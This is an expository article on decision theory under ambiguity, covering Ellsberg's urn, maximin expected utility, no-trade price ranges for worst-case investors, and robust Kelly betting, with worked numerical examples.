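# Abstention as a safe default in betting and decision problems under model uncertainty

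## Risk, uncertain probabilities and the option to decline

In decision theory, abstention is the choice not to bet, trade or intervene when one could. The textbook account treats it like any other option, to be chosen only if it has the highest expected utility. But when the decision-maker does not know the probabilities, under some decision rules the best choice is to abstain across a range of prices or conditions, while other rules only reduce the size of the bet. Economists have studied the question mostly through portfolios and prices, and statisticians, philosophers and control engineers have encountered it in their own work.

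The vocabulary is small. A *state* is one way the relevant part of the world could turn out. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Buying a share is an act, since it leaves the buyer richer in some states and poorer in others, and so is leaving the money in the bank. A utility function u measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. Given a probability p(s) for each state s, the expected utility of an act f is

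E[u(f)] = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

and an expected-utility maximizer takes the act for which this number is largest. Risk aversion enters through the shape of u. For a risk-averse person each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so a fair gamble lowers expected utility.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

The formula requires a value for p(s), and the economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people often don't have one. He reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that numerical probabilities can measure. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) reports that, for Knight, the other kind of uncertainty prevailed where nobody knew the relevant frequencies or could calculate them, or where the event was in some sense unique. Current writers mostly call this second kind *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, where the decision-maker is unsure of the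 probabilities as well as the outcome.

Many economists doubted that the distinction mattered for behaviour. Frank Ramsey and later the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed inferring a person's probabilities from their choices. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine treats rain as more likely, even if they say they don't know the probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a certain list of postulates acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event, so for that person no event falls into Knight's second category. Knight partly conceded the point, since he thought that a man who did not know the proportions of red and black balls in an urn would treat the two colours as equally likely if he had to bet.

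Ellsberg replied by describing an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II below and then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
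| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. There are only two prizes, so their utilities can be set at 1 and 0. Preferring I to II then means r > b, but preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. Changing the utility function cannot remove the contradiction, because all four bets use the same two prizes. The choices violate Savage's "sure-thing principle". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under this principle the yellow payoff should not affect the choice.

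Ellsberg had informal evidence against treating these choices as mistakes. He asked people to reconsider them in light of the postulates, and several sophisticated respondents, including Savage himself, kept their choices. Others, such as Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the pattern is robust in many experiments, though some later ones found it less common than its fame suggests. The article also describes Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's deflationary reading, in which people who are offered a bet suspect that the other side has rigged the odds, and a model with ordinary precise probabilities can accommodate that suspicion. This seems possible for any particular experiment, but it does not affect the logical point that the common choices are coherent enough to describe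 and cannot be described by a single probability.

### Choosing by the worst plausible model

Ellsberg noted that a person facing the urn has partial knowledge of the probabilities. The chance of red is 1/3, and the chance of black is some number between 0 and 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. The person can rule out every other distribution but has little reason to favour any of those that remain. The probability models that a decision-maker does not rule out form the *plausible set*. Philosophers also call it a credal set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia article compares it to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion.

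An act has one expected value for each model in the set. The smallest is its *lower expectation* and the largest is its *upper expectation*. A bet that pays 1 on black has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 2/3, while the same bet on red has 1/3 for both.

*Maximin expected utility* is the rule of choosing the act whose lowest expected utility over the plausible set is highest. In symbols, with C for the plausible set, one picks f to maximize

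min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

For the urn, the worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, and 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV. The rule therefore favors I over II and IV over III, which is the common pattern of choices.

The idea of guarding against the worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended it for problems in which the experimenter has no prior distribution over the unknown truth, or does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose published version dates from 1989, gave the rule the kind of foundation that Savage had given to expected utility. They listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that the preferences satisfy them exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities represent the person as a maximin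 chooser. Most of the conditions are routine. Two carry the weight:

- *Certainty-independence*: if a person prefers f to g, the preference survives when one mixes both with the same constant act, meaning an act with the same outcome in every state. Savage-style theories demand this for mixtures with any act at all.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

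The second condition is about hedging. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each ambiguous. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two to hold, the chance of winning is half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the ambiguity cancels. Mixing with a constant act leaves the ranking unchanged because a constant act has no ambiguity to offset that of another act.

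The "worst case" in the maximin rule is the worst *model* in the plausible set, and the rule still averages over states under that model. A rule based only on the worst *payoff* could not explain Ellsberg's choices, as he pointed out himself, because all four bets have the same worst payoff of $0 and the same best payoff of $100. The two rules agree only when the plausible set is so wide that it includes a model in which the worst state is certain. How cautious the maximin rule is therefore depends on the set, and the theorem does not provide a way to choose one. It shows that a person with such preferences behaves as if they had a particular set in mind, but not whether that set matches the evidence.

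Maximin expected utility is the usual starting point in finance, though there are other rules. Fan, He and Wu (2025) write in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* that standard investment models with ambiguity use it, but they also note that people sometimes seek ambiguity out.

### A security at an even-money price

Suppose a security costs 2 and pays 3 in state H and 1 in state L. Buying it is an even-money bet on H, since the buyer gains 1 if H occurs and loses 1 if L occurs. One forecaster puts the chance of H at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.7, and the investor can find no good reason to exclude either figure or anything in between.

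If p is the chance of H, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which ranges from 1.8 to 2.4. After subtracting the price of 2, the expected gain from buying one unit is 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to +0.4.

The investor can also sell short, receiving 2 now and owing whatever the security turns out to pay. The expected gain is then 1 − 2p, which ranges from −0.4 to +0.2. This is the negative of the buyer's expected gain, so the model that is worst for a buyer is best for a short seller. An investor who uses a single probability therefore cannot expect to lose on both trades. With a set of plausible probabilities, however, both trades can have negative lower expectations. At this price, the worst-case expected gains are −0.2 for buying one unit, −0.4 for shorting one and 0 for doing neither, so an investor whose utility is linear in money and who follows the maximin rule declines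 both trades.

This is related to the coin toss over the urn. An investor who buys one unit and shorts another has perfectly hedged between two ambiguous positions and holds nothing. When both sides of the bet are available at the same price, hedging is therefore equivalent to declining.

### One probability, one price

That refusal is unusual. An investor who has settled on a single probability, say p = 0.55, will buy some even if they are very risk-averse, because the expected payoff is 2.1 and each unit bought at a price of 2 brings an expected gain of 0.1.

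The reason is that the benefit and the burden of a bet grow at different speeds. Let w be the investor's wealth, θ the number of units bought (negative for a short sale), S the payoff and q the price. Expected utility is E[u(w + θ(S − q))]. Its slope at θ = 0 is

u′(w) · (E[S] − q),

and since u′(w) is positive, the slope has the sign of the expected gain. Curvature in u, which is where risk aversion sits, does not appear in the slope at all. It enters only with the square of the stake. For a small position at price 2 the change in expected utility, measured in money, is roughly 0.1θ − (A/2)θ², where A is the investor's degree of absolute risk aversion. Take A = 1. A holding of 0.01 units brings an expected gain of 0.001 and a risk cost of 0.00005, twenty times smaller. The best holding is about 0.1 units, and doubling A would halve it without ever bringing it to zero.

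Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits Kenneth Arrow with the general result that an expected-utility maximizer with differentiable utility always wants a sufficiently small stake in a bet with positive expected value. The same argument applies to short sales when the expected value is negative, so the investor holds nothing at exactly one price, here 2.1. At 2.09 they buy a little, and at 2.11 they sell a little short.

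Rabin showed that a "sufficiently small" stake can be much larger than a few pennies. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Then the same person must turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. That second refusal is hard to defend, so smooth risk aversion is a poor explanation for declining favourable bets, even when hundreds of dollars are at stake.

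The benchmark assumes that utility is smooth at the investor's current wealth, that trading costs nothing, and that the investor has no prior exposure, meaning that existing wealth does not depend on whether H occurs. The later argument relies on these conditions. Hildreth and Tesfatsion (1974), in *A Model of Choice with Uncertain Initial Prospect*, proved that the best position still has the sign of the expected gain if existing wealth is random but independent of the bet. If it is not independent, the price at which the investor wants no trade changes. Suppose an investor is so much richer in H that an extra unit of money there is worth half what it is worth in L. With p = 0.55, there is still only one price at which they want no trade, but it falls from 2.10 to about 1.76.

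Another condition is that the probability stays fixed as the price varies. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) constructs beliefs under which it changes. Suppose a trader thinks that the price carries information, so that the asset's expected value given any price in some range equals that price. A risk-neutral trader with a single definite belief of this kind has no reason to trade anywhere in the range. A range of prices without trade is therefore not proof of ambiguity. For an investor who learns nothing from the price, however, the two theories differ in the way Dow and Werlang (1988) described in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, with exactly one no-trade price under expected utility and a range of them under aversion to uncertainty.

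### What "safe" means

A *safe option* has the same expected utility under every plausible model. Its lower and upper expectations are therefore equal, and doubt about the model doesn't make its expected utility uncertain. Holding nothing in the running example is a safe option because its gain is 0 whether the chance of H is 0.4 or 0.7. In portfolio problems, the usual safe option is a riskless bond. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, Aboussalah (2026) works out how much doubt it takes before a worst-case investor holds only the bond.

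An option that is safe in this sense can still be risky. The bet on red in Ellsberg's urn loses two times in three, but it is safe because its chance of winning is 1/3 under every model in the set. Safety also depends on which models are in the set, so the same bet would no longer be safe if the number of red balls were uncertain.

Safe also does not mean harmless. If the chance of H is in fact 0.7, declining at a price of 2 gives up an expected gain of 0.4 on every unit the investor might have bought. A safe option can even guarantee a loss. If the investor has to pay a fee of 0.3 for staying out, declining is worth −0.3 under every model, but it is exactly as safe as before.

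Declining is no longer the best choice, however. Buying a unit has a worst case of −0.2, so a maximin investor would buy to avoid the fee. Even without a fee, declining is not the best choice if the price is low enough. At a price of 1.5, buying has an expected gain of at least 0.3 under every plausible model, so declining is safe but worse. An option's safety depends only on the option and the set of plausible models, while its optimality also depends on the available alternatives and the decision rule.

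The safe option can also require a trade. An investor who already owns ten units of the security and keeps them has an expected payoff between 18 and 24, depending on the model. For that investor, the safe option is to sell all ten at 2 and hold 20 in cash.

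## Why a worst-case bettor stays out over a range of prices

The maximin investor who declines to trade at a price of 2 would also decline at any other price between 1.8 and 2.4, the lower and upper expectations of the payoff. Risk aversion doesn't change these limits. The proof uses the same slope calculation that gave an investor with a single probability exactly one no-trade price, but takes a minimum over models.

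### Two slopes at zero

Suppose the investor's wealth w is certain. Let S be the security's payoff, q its price, C the plausible set and t the number of units held, with t negative for a short position. A maximin investor values the position at

V(t) = min over P in C of E_P[u(w + t(S − q))].

Holding nothing is worth V(0) = u(w), whatever the model. If the investor now buys a small amount, expected utility under any one model P changes by roughly

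t · u′(w) · (E_P[S] − q).

The payoff is bounded, so the error in this approximation shrinks faster than t for all models at once, and it is enough to minimize the approximation. Since t and u′(w) are positive, the minimum lies at the model with the lowest expected payoff. Just to the right of zero, then, V has the slope

u′(w) · (lower expectation − q).

For a short sale t is negative, which reverses the order, and the minimum lies at the model with the highest expected payoff. Just to the left of zero, V has the slope

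u′(w) · (upper expectation − q).

A small purchase helps only if the right-hand slope is positive, which requires a price below the lower expectation. A small short sale helps only if the left-hand slope is negative, because V then rises as t moves below zero. This requires a price above the upper expectation. At any price between the two expectations, V falls whether the bettor buys or sells short.

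V therefore has a *kink* at zero, meaning that its slopes on the two sides differ. This lets V peak at zero over a range of prices. Raising the price from 2 to 2.1 lowers both slopes, but the right-hand one stays negative and the left-hand one stays positive, so the best holding is still zero. With a single probability, the curve would be smooth and could peak at zero only if its slope there were exactly zero, which happens at just one price.

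The kink arises because the investor judges purchases and sales by different models. Under the maximin rule, a trade has to beat doing nothing under every plausible model, so the investor judges each trade by the model that is worst for it. A buyer loses in state L, so the worst plausible chance of H for a purchase is 0.4. A short seller loses in state H, so the worst chance for a sale is 0.7. Using both probabilities in one decision is consistent because neither is the investor's belief about H.

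Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019), in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity*, describe the result as a first-order premium, which does not vanish as the investment becomes small. The maximin investor wants a discount of 0.3 from 2.1, the expected payoff at a chance of 0.55, before buying even a hundredth of a unit. An investor who is sure of that chance wants a discount only for risk, and that discount shrinks to zero as the stake does. Worst-case reasoning can therefore account for refusals of small favourable bets, which smooth risk aversion explains badly, as Rabin showed. Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues (2008) note in *A Comment on “Ellsberg’s two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity”* that some forms of ambiguity aversion do not have this effect, because a no-trade range needs a kink at zero and some rules have none.

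### Large positions

The slopes settle the matter only for small positions. For larger ones the argument needs concave utility, that is, an investor who is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Such an investor never values a gamble above its expected value (Jensen's inequality). Suppose the price is at least 1.8 and the investor buys t units, with t as large as one likes. Under the model in which H has a chance of 0.4,

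E[u(w + t(S − q))] ≤ u(w + t(1.8 − q)) ≤ u(w).

The worst case over the whole set is no better than the result under this one model, so buying does not beat holding nothing. The same argument with a chance of 0.7 rules out short sales of any size when the price is at most 2.4.

The conclusion can fail if utility is not concave. Suppose a risk-seeking investor has wealth 5 and utility x². At a price of 2, buying one unit has a worst-case expected utility of 24, compared with 25 for holding nothing. Buying three units gives wealth of 8 in state H and 2 in state L, for a worst-case expected utility of 0.4 · 64 + 0.6 · 4 = 28, so the investor refuses small bets but accepts large ones.

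Outside the no-trade range, the maximin investor acts like an expected-utility maximizer who assigns H the probability worst for the chosen trade. The table compares the maximin investor with one who is sure that the chance of H is 0.55. Both have exponential utility with an absolute risk aversion of 1. Negative holdings are short positions.

| Price | Worst-case gain per unit bought | Worst-case gain per unit shorted | Units held, chance of H from 0.4 to 0.7 | Units held, chance of H 0.55 |
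|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 1.7 | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 2.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.13 | −0.45 |

The doubtful investor trades less even at prices where both investors trade. Doubling risk aversion would halve every holding in the table without changing the prices at which an investor holds nothing.

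The pattern also holds when there are more than two states. Kozhan, in *Multiple Priors and No-Transaction Region*, derives it for a stock with normally distributed returns, where the investor knows only that the mean lies in some interval. If the stock's mean return in excess of the riskless rate is positive throughout the interval, the investor buys an amount proportional to its lowest value. If it is negative throughout, the investor sells short in proportion to its highest value, the one nearest zero. If the mean excess return could be zero, the investor holds no stock. An investor who puts the mean excess return between −1% and 5% a year would therefore hold none, even though the midpoint is 2%.

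### A plausible model that makes every bet fair

The result can also be stated in terms of fair bets, and this version covers several bets at once. At price q the security is a fair bet if the chance of H is (q − 1)/2. At a price of 2 this is 0.5, which the investor considers plausible. At 1.7 it is 0.35 and at 2.5 it is 0.75, and the investor has ruled out both of those chances. In general, if the plausible set is closed and convex and the investor can take either side of each bet, staying out is optimal exactly when some plausible model makes every available bet fair.

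Suppose the investor considers a model under which no position has a positive expected gain. Under that model, a risk-averse investor cannot get expected utility above u(w), the utility of keeping wealth w and not betting. The worst case over all the models is no better, so no position beats staying out.

The other direction uses a minimax theorem. Imagine an opponent who chooses the model in order to hurt the investor. Under the maximin rule the investor moves first and the opponent replies. Since expected utility is concave in the position and linear in the model, the theorem implies that the order of moves makes no difference to the value:

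max over positions of (min over models) = min over models of (max over positions).

Suppose the opponent moves first. If no plausible model makes all the bets fair, then whichever model the opponent picks, the investor can respond with a small stake in a bet that has a positive expected gain under that model. The value of the game is therefore above u(w), the utility of staying out, so some position must also be better than staying out when the investor moves first.

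Aboussalah proves a version of this with Maurice Sion's minimax theorem, for an investor with logarithmic utility whose plausible set contains every model within a certain distance of a reference model. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of a portfolio and a model such that neither the investor nor the opponent can gain by changing only their own choice. In the running example at a price of 2, the investor holds nothing and the opponent chooses a chance of 0.5. Finance theorists call a model that prices every traded asset at its expected payoff a *pricing measure*. Aboussalah notes that, for any compact, convex plausible set, no risky position raises the guaranteed utility if and only if the set contains a pricing measure.

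We can therefore infer very little from a single refusal. An investor who declines at 2 acts just like someone who is certain that the chance of H is 0.5, and one who declines at 2.2 acts like someone who is certain that it is 0.6. But no single fixed probability can explain why an investor declines at both prices when nothing else has changed.

An investor whose set of models isn't convex may decline a bet even if none of those models makes the price fair. Suppose the investor considers only the two forecasts, which put the chance of H at 0.4 and 0.7. One forecaster thinks a price of 2 is too high and the other thinks it is too low. The investor still declines, because the worst cases for buying and selling are the same as they would be if the investor also considered every figure in between. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so adding mixtures of two models never changes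 the minimum. The mixture with weight 2/3 on the first forecast and 1/3 on the second makes the price fair.

When several bets are on offer, a maximin investor stays out only if a single plausible model makes all of them fair. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, one ticket pays 1 if the ball is black, another pays 1 if it is yellow, and each costs 0.4. The chance of each colour lies between 0 and 2/3, so the investor would neither buy nor sell either ticket if it were offered alone. Offered both, the investor would sell one of each. The sale brings in 0.8, and the seller owes 1 if the ball is not red, which has a chance of 2/3 under every plausible model. The expected gain is therefore about 0.13 whichever model is right, and a small enough stake is worth taking. No plausible model makes both tickets fair, because the chances of black and yellow would have to add up to 0.8 instead of 2/3. Each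 asset's own price range can therefore be misleading when the assets hedge each other.

When the investor can take only one side of a bet, the condition for staying out is weaker. Staying out is optimal exactly when, under at least one plausible model, no available bet has a positive expected gain. For example, an investor who cannot sell short stays out at every price from 1.8 upwards, including 2.6, where buying is a bad bet under every plausible model.

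### Dow and Werlang's theorem

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved the no-trade result using *Choquet expected utility* rather than starting from a set of models. In this theory, by the economist David Schmeidler, a person gives events weights that need not add up like probabilities.

A *capacity* v gives each event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event gets at least as much as any event it contains. v(A) and v(not A) need not sum to 1. Someone who knows little about H might set v(H) = 0.4 and v(L) = 0.3, leaving 0.3 unassigned.

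The *Choquet integral* takes the place of the expected value. One starts from the lowest payoff and climbs to the highest, multiplying each step up by the capacity of the event that the payoff reaches at least that level. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate this with an example from Mukerji and Tallon, in *An overview of economic applications of David Schmeidler's models of decision making*, which is the running example with exactly these capacities. Buying pays at least 1 for certain and 2 more in state H, so its integral is

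1 + 2 · v(H) = 1 + 2 · 0.4 = 1.8.

A short seller owes 3 in state H and 1 in state L. The lowest payoff is now −3, and the step up of 2 occurs in state L:

−3 + 2 · v(L) = −3 + 2 · 0.3 = −2.4.

A short seller therefore wants at least 2.4. In effect, the buyer gives H a weight of 0.4 and the short seller gives it 0.7, because the unassigned 0.3 always goes to the state where that bettor's payoff is lower. The weight switches in the same way under the maximin rule.

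Dow and Werlang assumed that wealth is certain, that utility is increasing, concave and twice differentiable, and that the capacity v is *convex*, which means that v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for any two events. Let I(S) be the Choquet integral of the payoff S. A risk-averse investor buys when the price is below I(S), sells short when it is above −I(−S), and takes no position at prices in between. For a convex capacity, I(S) is also the lowest expected payoff over the *core* of v, the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least its capacity. In the example, the core consists of all probabilities of H from 0.4 to 0.7. Dow and Werlang's theorem therefore restates the slope argument for plausible sets that are the core of some convex capacity.

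Chateauneuf and Ventura asked how much of this is necessary. For an investor with Choquet expected utility and a smooth, increasing utility function, they proved that the no-trade range exists for every asset exactly when two conditions hold:

- v(A) + v(not A) ≤ 1 for every event A
- the utility function is concave

A ticket that pays 1 if A happens shows why the capacity condition is necessary. The investor will pay at most v(A) for the ticket and will sell it for no less than 1 − v(not A). The buying price is no higher than the selling price only if v(A) and v(not A) sum to at most 1. If v(H) and v(L) were both 0.6, the running example would have a buying price of 2.2 and a selling price of 1.8. At a price of 2, the investor would then be willing to take either side of the bet.

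The condition is much weaker than convexity. Suppose there are three states, and v is 0.4 for each single state and 0.5 for each pair. The values of v for a state and its complement then sum to 0.9, so there is a no-trade range. For a security that pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, the range is 1.9 to 2.1. But the core is empty, because no probability distribution can give all three states at least 0.4. The investor therefore stays out over a range of prices without applying the maximin rule to any plausible set.

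Chateauneuf and Ventura also translated the two conditions into attitudes. The investor must be attracted by perfect hedges, meaning that if a mixture of two assets gives a guaranteed amount, that amount is at least as good as the less attractive asset. An equal mixture of buying the security and shorting it at the same price yields exactly zero, so an investor with this attitude cannot prefer both positions to holding nothing. The investor must also like to diversify between equally good assets whose payoffs rise and fall together. This preference reflects only risk aversion, because such assets do not hedge each other.

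Their version of the theorem allows negative payoffs, so it also covers insurance. An insurer with the capacities above would cover a loss of 2 in state L only for a premium above 1.2, which is the loss multiplied by the highest plausible chance of L. A risk-neutral insurer who put the chance of L at 0.45 would accept any premium above 0.9.

### When the investor chooses before seeing the price

So far the investor has seen the price before choosing. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* shows that this timing matters a great deal. A limit order sets in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price.

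Suppose the price will be drawn uniformly from between 1 and 3, independently of the state, and a risk-neutral investor may buy or short at most one unit. An order that copies the behaviour described above buys below 1.8, shorts above 2.4 and does nothing in between. A second order buys at any price below 2.1 and shorts at any price above. It makes extra purchases with probability 0.15, at an average price of 1.95, and extra short sales with the same probability, at an average price of 2.25. The extra trades cancel on average, so their expected payoff does not depend on the chance of H, and they add an expected gain of 0.15 · 0.30 = 0.045 under every model. The order with the gap is therefore never the best one.

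The random price hedges the ambiguity, as the coin toss between black and yellow does in Ellsberg's urn. The paper proves more generally that any limit order a maximin investor would choose is also optimal for some expected-utility maximizer with the same utility function, even when prices carry information and investors are risk-averse. This limits what a no-trade range can explain in markets where people place orders in advance. But the hedge works only while the price is unknown. Once the investor learns that the price is 1.95, the offsetting sale at 2.25 is no longer possible, and someone who applied the maximin rule again then would refuse to buy.

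### From one investor to market prices

If investors stay out over a range of prices, the market price might be able to move freely within that range. Epstein and Wang (1994), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing Under Knightian Uncertainty*, extended Robert Lucas's standard asset-pricing model to investors with a set of probability models. In this type of model, a single investor represents the whole market and owns everything in it, and an equilibrium price is one at which that investor does not want to buy or sell. If the value of the investor's position has a kink at the investor's current holdings, more than one price can be an equilibrium. Epstein and Wang found that equilibrium prices are indeterminate under specified conditions, and they suggest that "animal spirits" may then play a role. The price could move without any change in the economy's resources. The model contains no trade, though,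 because it has only one investor.

We can't safely infer from one investor's abstention over a range of prices that a market will behave the same way. Mandler (2013), in *Endogenous indeterminacy and volatility of asset prices under ambiguity*, explains that the kink exists only where the investor's consumption is the same in the states that matter. An investor who is even slightly richer in H than in L has one worst-case model, in which H has a probability of 0.4, and a small trade does not change that model.

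Suppose that everyone in a market has linear utility and considers chances of H from 0.4 to 0.7 plausible, and that total wealth is a little higher in H. At least one investor must then be wealthier in H. Such an investor would sell the security at any price above 1.8, but nobody would buy it, and below 1.8 everyone wants to buy, so the price must be exactly 1.8. One such investor is enough to fix the price, however many others would stay out between 1.8 and 2.4. Mandler therefore concludes that the no-trade argument does not by itself make market prices indeterminate. They can be indeterminate if, for example, an asset's return also has an ambiguous part specific to that asset, a condition he finds in Epstein and Wang's work.

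His own proposal is to let people invest in production. If the economy is poorer in one state, they invest in output for that state until total wealth is the same in both. At that point the worst-case model switches and the return on further investment drops abruptly, so investment tends to stop there. Once the investment is in place, a range of prices clears the market, and a tiny disturbance then has a large effect on the price. In the example, even the slightest extra wealth in H puts the price at 1.8, and the slightest extra in L puts it at 2.4.

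## How much doubt stops a bet

So far we have fixed the plausible set and varied the price. We can also fix the price and ask how wide the set must become before the investor stops betting. The answer depends on how favourable the bet looks under the *reference model*, the single model the investor takes as the best estimate.

### A Kelly bet at even money

In 1956 John Kelly proposed staking the share of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For a gambler who faces the same bet again and again, this rule gives the fastest long-run growth. When the security trades at its even-money price of 2, a gambler who stakes a share f of wealth on H multiplies it by 1 + f if H occurs and by 1 − f if L occurs. If p is the chance of H, the expected logarithmic growth per bet is

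p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is largest at f = 2p − 1. With a reference chance of 0.55, the full Kelly stake is 10% of wealth, and wealth grows by about 0.5% per bet in the long run.

If the gambler knows the chance of H only to within d, every value from 0.55 − d to 0.55 + d is plausible. A bet on H does worst at 0.55 − d, so a maximin gambler stakes a fraction 2(0.55 − d) − 1 = 0.1 − 2d of wealth. The stake reaches zero at d = 0.05, where an even chance becomes plausible. It stays at zero for any larger d, because a bet on L would be attractive only if every plausible chance of H were below 0.5. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 in the earlier sections corresponds to d = 0.15, three times the value at which the gambler stops betting.

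| d | Plausible chances of H | Stake | Guaranteed growth per bet | Growth per bet if the chance is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.01 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 8% | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| 0.02 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 6% | 0.18% | 0.42% |
| 0.03 | 0.52 to 0.58 | 4% | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| 0.04 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the reference model is right, a little caution reduces growth only slightly. At d = 0.02 the gambler stakes 40% less but loses only about a sixth of the growth, because the growth curve is flat near its peak. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, approximate growth by 2aδ − a²/2, where 0.5 + δ is the true chance of winning and a is the fraction of wealth staked. Growth peaks at a = 2δ and falls to zero at a = 4δ. A gambler who stakes 10% will therefore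 lose wealth in the long run if the true chance is below about 0.525, even though each bet still has a positive expected gain at 0.52, for example. Misjudging the chance by ξ reduces growth by about 2ξ², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Many gamblers guard against such errors with *fractional Kelly*, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. The worst-case rule subtracts a fixed amount instead. With d = 0.03, it cuts the stake from 20% to 14% when the reference chance is 0.60, from 10% to 4% when it is 0.55, and from 6% to nothing when it is 0.53. Half-Kelly would stake 10%, 5% and 3% in the same cases. Unlike half-Kelly, which accepts every bet that looks favourable, the worst-case rule declines those with the smallest edge.

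Fear of large losses doesn't stop a favorable bet either. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) prove that a Kelly gambler who can only back bets stakes nothing exactly when no available bet has a positive expected profit. They then limit how likely the gambler's wealth is to fall below a chosen level, and the condition for staying out remains the same. Suppose the gambler wants at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 70% of starting wealth. In the even-money example with a known 0.55 chance of winning, this limit cuts the stake from 10% of wealth to about 2.7%, and even a stricter limit wouldn't cut it to zero.

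### Bets on many outcomes

With two outcomes, the worst plausible model is just one end of an interval. With more outcomes, finding it is an optimization problem in its own right. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, consider a gambler who divides wealth among many bets, one of which is cash. Let b be the shares of wealth in each bet, π the probabilities of the outcomes and R_k(b) the factor by which wealth grows in outcome k. The gambler chooses b to maximize

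min over π in Π of Σ π_k ln R_k(b),

where Π is the plausible set. The difficulty is that Π usually contains infinitely many models. Sun and Boyd use duality to turn the inner minimization into a maximization over some extra variables. Both steps are then maximizations, and standard software can solve them together as one convex problem. They work this out for several kinds of plausible set:

- all mixtures of a finite list of models, such as the forecasts of several experts
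- all models that satisfy given linear constraints, including a *box* that puts a lower and an upper limit on each outcome's probability
- an ellipsoid around the reference model
- all models within a given divergence of the reference model, where KL divergence is one of several options
- all models within a given Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between outcomes and how far

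The shape of the set can matter as much as its size. For instance, a Wasserstein set can include models that give positive probability to an outcome the reference model rules out, but a KL set never does.

Sun and Boyd illustrate the method with an invented 20-horse race. The gambler can bet on each horse to finish first or second, so there are 190 possible outcomes. A box set lets each outcome's probability differ from its reference value by up to 26% of that value. Ordinary Kelly bets grow wealth by 4.3% per race under the reference model but lose 2.2% in the worst case. The robust bets grow it by 2.2% under the reference model but still gain 0.7% in their own worst case. With a ball-shaped set, the robust bets also grow wealth by 2.2% under the reference model, and by 0.4% in the worst case.

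We can't infer from these figures how much doubt a real gambler should have, because Sun and Boyd chose the size of both sets so that the ordinary Kelly bets would lose 2.2%. But the example shows that a lot of doubt need not stop all betting. The guaranteed gain of 0.7% beats the zero growth of holding cash, so no model in the box makes all 20 bets unfavourable.

### The nearest pricing measure

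KL divergence gives a single number for the amount of doubt, however many outcomes there are. The divergence of a model P from the reference model P₀ is

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(s) · ln(P(s)/P₀(s)).

It is zero only if the two models agree, and it measures how quickly data generated by P would reveal that P₀ is wrong. For an even chance compared with a reference chance of 0.55, it is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.005.

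A gambler who considers every model within 0.005 of the reference model therefore stops betting. This is a small amount of doubt. If the chance of H were really 0.5, each bet would add only 0.005 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 0.5 over 0.55. After 200 bets the log ratio would average 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

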